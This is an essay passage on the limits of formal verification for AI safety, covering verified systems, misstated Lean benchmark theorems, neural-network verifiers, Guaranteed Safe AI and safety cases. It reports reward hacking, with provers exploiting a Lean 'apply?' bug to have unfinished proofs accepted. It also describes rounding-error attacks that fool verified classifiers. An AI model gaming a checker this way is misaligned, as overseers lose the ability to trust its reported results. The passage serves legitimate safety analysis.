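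Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found much the same pattern in larger programs. They spent more than eight months on three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers and found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs in their protocols, so the proofs clearly helped.

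Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. For example, one system used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose a message or deliver it twice. Fonseca and colleagues showed what could happen as a result:

1. Alice stores the word "NA", then replaces it with "Request".
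2. Bob reads "Request" and stores "Reply".
3. The network delivers Alice's first message again, and a server puts "NA" back.
4. Carol reads Bob's "Reply", then looks for the request he was replying to and finds "NA".

The system was supposed to prevent this, since nobody should see an effect without its cause. The proof was valid under its assumptions about the network.

Two more bugs were in specifications. One specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could make the system act twice without violating the specification. The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could let an incorrect program pass as verified.

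Fonseca and colleagues left operating systems, hardware and the core of the verifiers out of their study, so these numbers don't show that checkers are rarely at fault. They did show that a few hundred lines of connecting code can cause serious problems, and that ordinary testing is good at finding them. Their toolkit, which tests only the unverified parts, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Misstated theorems

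Lean benchmarks give a better idea of how often people write the wrong theorem. These benchmarks contain mathematical problems that people have translated into Lean for AI systems to prove. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five widely used benchmarks and several later versions of them, about 10,000 problems in all. Their software raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases it also mechanically confirmed a fault, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem or showing that its assumptions contradict each other. Many problems appear in more than one version, so these figures don't give an error rate.

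Some of the faults are easy to make and hard to see:

- A theorem about vector spaces left out the condition that the space has finitely many dimensions, which the original exercise included.
- A problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version left out the second half.
- A problem about the smallest period of a sequence assumed that no smaller number is a period. In the Lean definition, 0 is a period of everything, so the assumption could never be true, and anything followed from it.
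- One problem was already false in English, because its writer had swapped two variables.

Lean's arithmetic causes further trouble. Every calculation in Lean has to give some answer, so dividing by zero gives 0. Subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives 0. Suppose that someone wants to specify that the shop's AI agent never refunds more than $100, and writes

100 − refund ≥ 0.

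This specification is correct for ordinary integers. With natural numbers, every refund satisfies it, because subtraction stops at 0, so 100 − 1,000,000 is 0. An agent that gives away a million dollars therefore meets the specification, and every checker in the Lean Kernel Arena should accept the proof.

Even when the statement is correct, the proof must still reach the kernel. A bug in the search command "apply?" could make older versions of Lean report success without a finished proof. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three of the proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. They expect any prover trained by reinforcement learning to find and exploit loopholes that increase its reward.

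Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu separate the two questions in *ProofGate*, their audit of published proofs. All 635 proofs they checked from two leading systems passed a kernel-level inspection. On one benchmark, however, they estimated that 15.2% of the formal statements didn't match the original problems. The estimate comes from software that compares the meanings of texts, so it may be wrong about individual problems, but it is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert judgement. A third system's "released proofs" were the benchmark's own statements with a placeholder in place of each proof.

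A person can inspect a theorem's statement without reading its proof. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, suggested tracing every definition that the main theorem uses, copying the theorem and those definitions into a separate project without any proofs, and having a person read that. Software can then confirm that the full proof proves the same statement, as the tool comparator now does. Rute also suggested testing each definition by proving small theorems that only the intended definition would satisfy. For the shop, one such theorem is that a refund of $1,000,000 violates the policy, a test the faulty specification would fail.

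Rute was discussing an AI-written proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem. Mathematicians had known this result for about a century, so nobody would have doubted it if the new proof had turned out to be wrong. A safety specification for a new AI system has no such history, and Rute expected human review to become a bottleneck.

This table sorts the errors by what failed:

| Error | What failed |
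|---|---|
| Lean-zip's archive reader accepts a false size | Statement (nobody had written one) |
| Lean reserves too little memory | Runtime |
| 11 bugs in the distributed systems' connecting code | Model of the network, disk or operating system |
| 2 bugs in their specifications | Statement |
| 3 bugs in their verification tools | Verification tools |
| 398 confirmed faults in Lean benchmarks | Mostly the statement |

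A second proof checker might have caught some of the three bugs in the verification tools, but it would not have caught the others.

### What a verifier proves about a neural network

An image classifier is a neural network that gives every possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest one. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier choose a different label, so researchers try to prove that this can't happen near a particular image. The property is called local robustness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, define it in essentially this way, for an image x₀ that the network gives the label t, and a limit ε:

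For every image x, if no pixel value in x differs from the corresponding value in x₀ by more than ε, then score_t(x) > score_i(x) for every other label i.

This doesn't require t to be the right label. A network that is consistently wrong about an image is robust there.

Even a small colour picture contains about 3,000 numbers, so nobody can try every x. Verifiers make use of the network's structure instead. In the simplest networks, each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, give a toy example with two inputs, here called p and q, and two such units:

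- a = 2p + q, or 0 if that is negative
- b = q − p, or 0 if that is negative
- y = 2b − a

Suppose that the network labels an image "stop sign" unless the output y reaches 1.5. The image x₀ has p = q = 0.5, which gives y = −1.5, and ε is 0.5. Both inputs can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. A verifier could argue as follows:

1. b is at most 1 and a is at least 0, so y is at most 2. This is quick to work out, but it doesn't exclude 1.5.
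2. If q − p is negative, then b is 0 and y = −a, which is at most 0.
3. Otherwise b = q − p, so y = 2(q − p) − (2p + q) = q − 4p, which is at most 1.
4. In both cases y is below 1.5, so the label is always "stop sign".

An "incomplete" verifier may stop after the first step and return "unknown", while a "complete" one keeps splitting cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, though it may run out of time. Each unit can double the number of cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in one standard test have only 300 units, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The best verifiers compute tighter bounds so that they rarely have to split.

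An annual competition measures how far these methods reach. In the 2025 round, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the winning tool settled 2,575 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,493 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,082. (VNN-COMP (2026) scheduled the next round for July 2026, so the record may have improved.)

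The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, but some of the questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the family that includes today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition's benchmark for image transformers used networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. The benchmark's designers had simplified these networks to make them easier to verify, and the networks got only about 60% of ordinary images right.

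Even a proof about a small model can leave questions open. One of the benchmarks tests whether a small classifier reliably recognises, for example, that someone is asking a chatbot if it is a robot. A larger, unverified model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box in 30-dimensional space that contains all of them. The verifier then tries to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

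### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. If a typical program adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then adds 0.3, it gets 0.6000000000000001, but if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, it gets 0.6. Two programs that run the same network may therefore give slightly different scores if they add numbers in a different order.

Jia and Rinard used this to find images that a network mislabels even though a complete verifier had declared it robust there:

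1. They took an image for which the verifier had confirmed robustness, and darkened it until the verifier would only just confirm it.
2. They found the permitted change that brought the network closest to choosing another label.
3. They made random changes of less than a millionth to the pixels, staying within the limit ε, until rounding tipped the network over.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method of calculation, which also rounds most heavily, failed on half of the images.

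*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test images, so the problem may matter in practice even though this attack needs a darkened image at the very edge of what the verifier will accept. Verifying the network for ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 would leave a margin, but Jia and Rinard say nobody has proved that any particular margin is enough. They also designed a network that an incomplete verifier wrongly approved, and showed how an attacker could add layers that magnify a tiny rounding error ten million times. A margin that is enough for honestly trained networks may therefore not be enough for a network designed to exploit rounding errors.

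The rounding error is a failure of the model, because the theorem describes an ideal network and the computer runs a slightly different one. It can also be a failure of the tools, because the verifier's own calculations may be rounded. Some verifiers allow for rounding by keeping sufficiently wide upper and lower bounds on every intermediate result. This works only if the verifier's developers know how the deployed network does its arithmetic. Designers can also restrict the network's values to steps larger than any possible rounding error and round the result to the nearest step.

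The competition's organisers ran into the problem in 2025, when some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another. They published two sets of results. Under the stricter rule for accepting counterexamples, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 wrong or unsupported answers. With a tolerance of one millionth, five tools gave a total of 495. Most of those came from a tool that samples inputs instead of proving anything, but 58 came from the other four. The true number may be higher, because on most problems the organisers can catch a false "safe" only if another tool finds a counterexample.

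### Certificates for neural networks

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "safe" needs a certificate. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022) added certificates to Marabou, a complete verifier, and tested it on 180 questions about the collision-avoidance networks.

For the toy network, the certificate would record the split on q − p and a few multipliers for each case. When q − p isn't negative, the checker takes the equation for y, adds twice the equation for b and subtracts the equation for a. The result is y = q − 4p, which can't be 1.5 or more if p and q lie between 0 and 1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

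The verifier Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording a proof, so the proof doesn't cover that step. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) says that Marabou's own proof checker is a C++ program that rounds its calculations, so it could make the same kind of mistake as the verifier.

Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker that calculates with exact numbers, using Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. They proved that the checker uses the Farkas lemma correctly and that the two halves of each split cover every possibility. They did not prove that the whole checker is sound, which they left to future work.

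On 90 questions about a network that steers a small robot, the new checker took about 2,000 times as long as the old one, at about 106 seconds per proof instead of 0.05. Checking the proofs also took more than a hundred times as long as Marabou had needed to find them, whereas people want a certificate to be faster to check than to find. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowness to data structures they chose for being easy to reason about, so a faster version may be possible. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every "safe" verdict.

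An exact checker still doesn't solve Jia and Rinard's problem, because it confirms a theorem about the ideal network, while the robot runs a network that rounds. They point out that exact results apply only to a network that also calculates exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supported exact calculation.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

People will want more from an AI system than stable labels. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal for provably safe systems would require code to come with proofs. It would also require hardware to operate only if it can verify that certain conditions hold, so that a dangerous AI couldn't simply use an unprotected machine. Their main argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is mathematically impossible.

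David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others set out a general framework in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). It has three parts:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

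The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the system has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a blackout.

Several problems in the 2025 competition are small versions of this, and they show how much the guarantee depends on the world model. In one set of nine control tasks, the verifier has to confirm that, anywhere within a bounded range, a system that starts in a safe state will stay in one. Each task includes the rules of motion and has between two and six variables.

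Another problem concerns a small drone. The real equations of its motion are hard for verifiers to handle, so the designers trained a small neural network to imitate them and asked for a proof about that network instead. A third concerns a system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft on a taxiway. A generative network produces the camera images, with two numbers representing everything that varies in the surroundings. A proof covers only the images that network can produce, which may not include a flock of birds or a puddle reflecting the sun. A fourth concerns electricity grids, and its designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they consider don't exactly match physical laws.

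These simplifications are sensible for a competition, but in a real safety argument, someone would have to show that the difference between each model and what it represents is harmless.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argued in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) that we should not expect strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. Like Fetzer, he started from the gap between a proof and the thing it describes. The threats that worry people most involve things like human biology and society, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect set of laws, we would need accurate, current measurements of the world to apply them.

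Engineers might prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never produces a sequence on a list of dangerous ones. To prove that it never produces anything dangerous, they would need a theory that predicts what any sequence will do in a human body, and biologists don't have one. The specification would be just as hard to write, because "dangerous" depends on the dose, the person and what else is in the test tube. Seshia, who had warned with Sadigh that an AI system's environment is hard to model, nevertheless co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI".

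Part of the reply is that the framework's guarantees are explicitly relative to the world model, rather than certain. People can read and criticise this model, unlike the inside of a large neural network. It also doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second. If its brakes slow it by exactly 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 29 metres to stop. The engineers can assume only that the brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second, and prove that the car is safe if it always keeps 50 metres clear. They then don't have to model the tyres, the road surface or the weather in detail.

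On ice, the figure may be 1, and the car needs 200 metres to stop. The proof then no longer applies, so the car also has to detect when the proof's assumption fails and slow down in time. Dalrymple's plans include this kind of monitoring, with a simpler backup system that takes over. This works if there is a safe fallback and the warning comes early enough.

This seems a good answer to Dickson for braking distances, electricity grids and refunds. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose AI whose specification is to do no serious harm, because nobody knows which assumptions are cautious. A powerful optimiser makes this problem worse. If it searches for the plan that scores best in the model, it will tend to pick plans that the model scores too highly, even if such plans are rare.

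The checker is usually not the main concern, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose engineers have proved that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in a million. Suppose also that the chance would be 5% if the proof did not apply. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the checker wrongly accepted the proof adds 0.0001 × 0.05, or 5 in a million, to the yearly risk. A 1 in 100 chance that the world model leaves out something important adds 500 in a million. Making the checker ten times as reliable would hardly change the total.

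Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing the framework through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The plan is for AI systems to help experts write world models and specifications, then produce solutions with proofs that a "gatekeeper" checks before anyone uses the solutions. The intended applications are specific, such as running an electricity grid, which is a sensible place to start given the objections. As of 2026, a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose language model still looks far off, since verifiers entered in competitions struggle with transformers more than a million times smaller.

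### Safety cases

Other industries already have a way to combine proofs with weaker evidence, called a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write safety cases. Joshua Clymer and colleagues recommended them for advanced AI in "Safety Cases" (2024), and OpenAI made a proposal on them in September 2026.

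Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the AI system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that other safeguards would stop it if it tried, that it can be trusted not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The last kind leads back to the regress, because someone has to establish that the advisers are credible.

A small safety case for the shop's refund agent might look like this:

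| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A limit of $100 per refund is enough to protect the shop | The owner's judgement, and records of past losses |
| The formal specification expresses that limit | A person reads it, and tests confirm that it forbids a refund of $1,000,000 |
| The agent's code meets the specification | A proof, checked by two separate programs |
| The payment service reads the amount in dollars, and pays each refund only once | Tests of the connection between the two systems |
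| The shop's server runs the code that the proof is about | A comparison of the installed files with the verified ones |

The first row is the easiest to overlook. The agent could issue ten thousand refunds of $99 to the same customer without breaking the limit. A reviewer who asks what the limit is for would probably notice this, and the owner could add a limit on the daily total to the specification.
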